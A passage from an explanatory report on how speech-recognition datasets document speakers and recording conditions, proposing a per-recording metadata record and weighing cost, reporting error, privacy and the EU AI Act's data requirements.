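| Speakers' gender | 7 | 1 |
| Details of the audio format | 6 | 0 |
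| Recording environment | 1 | 3 |
| Recording hardware | 0 | 1 |
| Speakers' education | 0 | 0 |
| Limitations of the dataset | 0 | 0 |

Dataset creators mostly documented what they could learn from the files themselves. Of the nine datasets, only CHiME-5 described its recording environment. It comes from the competitions on speech in everyday settings, where the surroundings are part of the task. One other dataset implied its hardware because it consists of telephone calls, which gives little information about the type of telephone. Nine datasets are too few to estimate how common these omissions are, but the sample includes LibriSpeech and Common Voice, which many researchers use.

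Reid and Williams also interviewed 13 people who work with voice data or similar material. One had used a popular dataset for some time before listening to it and noticing that all the voices were North American. This information was in the accompanying paper, but the interviewee had not seen it. Another said that one person cannot listen to 100,000 hours of audio, and thought that knowing the exact recording conditions would lead to much better work.

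Agnew and colleagues found 175 audio datasets in research papers posted between May 2023 and May 2024, and examined nine large or popular ones. To assess representation, they checked whether the documentation covered eight attributes of the people recorded, including age, gender, accent, race and disability. The documentation for all nine omitted race and disability. Income was not among the eight attributes.

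Several members of the team also listened to samples. In Common Voice, background noise often drowned out the speech, and some recordings included the keyboard click made when the volunteer stopped recording. GigaSpeech, which combines audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos, ranged from studio-quality recordings to ones made with poor microphones in noisy places. This qualitative check cannot establish what share of the recordings was noisy or who made them. Still, the variation was large enough for a few listeners to notice, and the documentation rarely describes it.

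### A minimal record for each recording

No standard form for individual recordings exists, but the experiments on noise, microphones and phone lines suggest which fields would be most useful.

| Field | Example | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Device type | Budget Android phone | The recording app |
| Distance | Within reach of the speaker's arm | The speaker, from three choices |
| Place | Home | The speaker, from a short list |
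| Sampling rate and codec | 16,000 Hz, Opus | The recording app |
| Estimated SNR | 14 dB | Software, from the audio |
| Overlapping speech | Television in background | The transcriber |
| Income band | Up to $50,000, household of four | The speaker, once, at sign-up |

Some of these fields overlap, but none can replace the others. A quiet bystander had a large effect in the smart-glasses experiment, but an SNR estimate would largely fail to capture it. Knowing the device type would not show whether a speaker held the phone near the mouth or left it across the room. Knowing the place helps researchers judge whether noise is part of the speaker's ordinary life or a result of how the data were collected.

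The income field includes household size, which the Fair-Speech bands leave out. Every field also needs to allow "unknown" as an answer, in line with McMillan-Major and Bender's advice, so that readers do not mistake a guess for a measurement.

Dataset makers could keep the metadata for a recording even when they discard the audio. In the invented example, the 250 rejected recordings would still have rows showing their SNR and income band, so anyone could calculate how rejecting them had changed the dataset.

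### Cost and missing information

A record of the recording conditions takes almost no storage. A seven-second recording at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits is 224,000 bytes, and the record might need 100. The speakers' time is a larger burden. Fair-Speech contains 26,471 recordings by 593 people, about 56 hours of speech. If answering the questions on distance and place took 20 seconds, asking before every recording would take 147 hours, nearly three times as long as the speech. Asking once per session would take little more than three hours if each person recorded in a single session.

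One practitioner whom Reid and Williams interviewed suggested a similar quick form that appears whenever a new speaker registers. Some answers would become wrong if the speaker moved from the kitchen to the bus during a session, so the app could ask again when the estimated SNR changes sharply.

More funding would not fill every gap in the documentation of existing collections. Software can estimate SNR in old recordings and transcribers can mark overlapping speech, but nobody can reliably recover the speaker's income or distance from the microphone. The file's codec may also be misleading, because a file stored without compression may have passed through a phone network first.

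Agnew and colleagues report that 24% of the speech datasets were scraped from other sources. The makers of scraped datasets usually have no contact with the speakers, so a full record of recording conditions is realistic mainly for new collections. It would be most useful in test sets, which are much smaller than training sets and provide the evidence for gaps between groups.

### Unreliable answers

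People misjudge distances, get used to the noise around them and may not want to state their income. Random mistakes in what they report usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose half of all recordings are noisy, the WER is 6% for quiet recordings and 25% for noisy ones, as in the earlier example, and speakers mislabel a fifth of each kind. The recordings labelled quiet would have a WER of 9.8% and those labelled noisy 21.2%, so the measured gap would be 11.4 points instead of 19.

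Systematic reporting mistakes are worse than random ones because they can distort comparisons between groups. If people in noisy homes tend to describe them as quiet, a comparison of homes recorded as equally noisy would attribute some of the errors caused by noise to their speech. This is the main reason to have the device and software fill in as many fields as possible.

Software also makes systematic errors when estimating SNR. Many methods estimate the noise level from the pauses between words, so a recording from a phone that silences those pauses, as the Moto G9 Power did in the test of 20 smartphones, would appear to have an excellent SNR even in a loud room. If the app can detect whether noise suppression is on, an eighth field should record this. Dataset makers could also check the estimates by having people listen to a random sample from each income band.

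### Privacy

Recording conditions can help identify speakers. The existing labels already divide the Fair-Speech speakers into 146 combinations, with an average of about four people in each. If the speakers used 20 phone models, adding the model would allow 2,920 combinations, nearly five for every speaker, and would single out many speakers. Even three broad classes of device would allow 438 combinations, with an average of little more than one person in each.

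Leaving the device out of a dataset's documentation would not fully hide it, because each device leaves a trace in its recordings. In *End-to-end Recording Device Identification Based on Deep Representation Learning*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to tell 45 devices apart by these traces, using 514 sentences from each. An investigator with the right reference recordings might therefore identify the device from the sound alone, though a written label makes it known to anyone who reads the documentation.

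Income is more sensitive, because a stranger cannot easily hear it in a recording. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend reporting demographic information for the whole dataset, not for individuals. This protects speakers, but it would make Fair-Speech's comparisons between income bands impossible. Agnew and colleagues add that a recorded voice can itself identify someone, and that publishing voices with names is especially risky because a fraudster could use them to imitate the speaker.

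A reasonable compromise is to publish the audio with the recording conditions and hold back the income bands. Researchers could apply for access to the bands, and the augmented datasheet already has a question on which parts of a dataset are available only on request. The dataset's makers could instead run the tests themselves and publish WER by income and noise level, leaving out any cell with too few speakers, though outsiders would then have to trust their calculations.

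Speakers also need to agree to the release of this information, which another datasheet question covers. Consent is not always enough. Herron and colleagues note that some countries restrict the analysis of ethnic minorities, and they call collecting better-labelled data "both expensive and ethically fraught".

### Forms that nobody fills in

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot control how people use their datasheet. Interviews by Reid and Williams suggest that habit is a large part of the problem. Practitioners complained that there is no common format, and one team had copied the structure of a well-known dataset without much thought. People may therefore keep using formats they already know instead of adopting a new one.

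If a widely used collection tool or a popular new test set included the seven fields, teams that copied it would adopt them by default. Machine-readable fields would be more useful than a page of prose, because a researcher could select every recording made at home below 10 dB with one command.

There is little evidence that documentation leads to fairer systems. Reid and Williams cite an experiment in which engineers with a datasheet were better at noticing ethical problems in a dataset, but noticing a problem does not by itself lower error rates. The case for documenting the conditions of each recording depends less on changing attitudes, because the records would allow a comparison that is otherwise impossible, even if only a few researchers ever made it.

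Documentation also helps less when companies keep their data private. Agnew and colleagues counted 77 proprietary datasets in the papers they reviewed, and the owners had not released 61 of them. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend publishing the documentation even when the data must stay private, which would at least show how a company had filtered its recordings.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to requiring some of this documentation but does not mention microphones or background noise. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. Providers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be sufficiently representative and take account of the setting where people will use the system. The Act's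 annex on technical documentation mentions datasheets that describe where training data came from and how the provider cleaned it.

A regulator could reasonably read these duties as covering recording conditions. For software that scores recorded job interviews, for example, the setting includes applicants' own homes and phones, because applicants will use them to record their answers. But a provider could argue that a general description of its data is enough. Article 10 would usually not apply to an ordinary dictation app.

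The Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the dates in force may have changed.

Since August 2025, a separate rule has required providers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. It is unlikely to improve the documentation of speech datasets, because the European Commission's guidelines give a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose.
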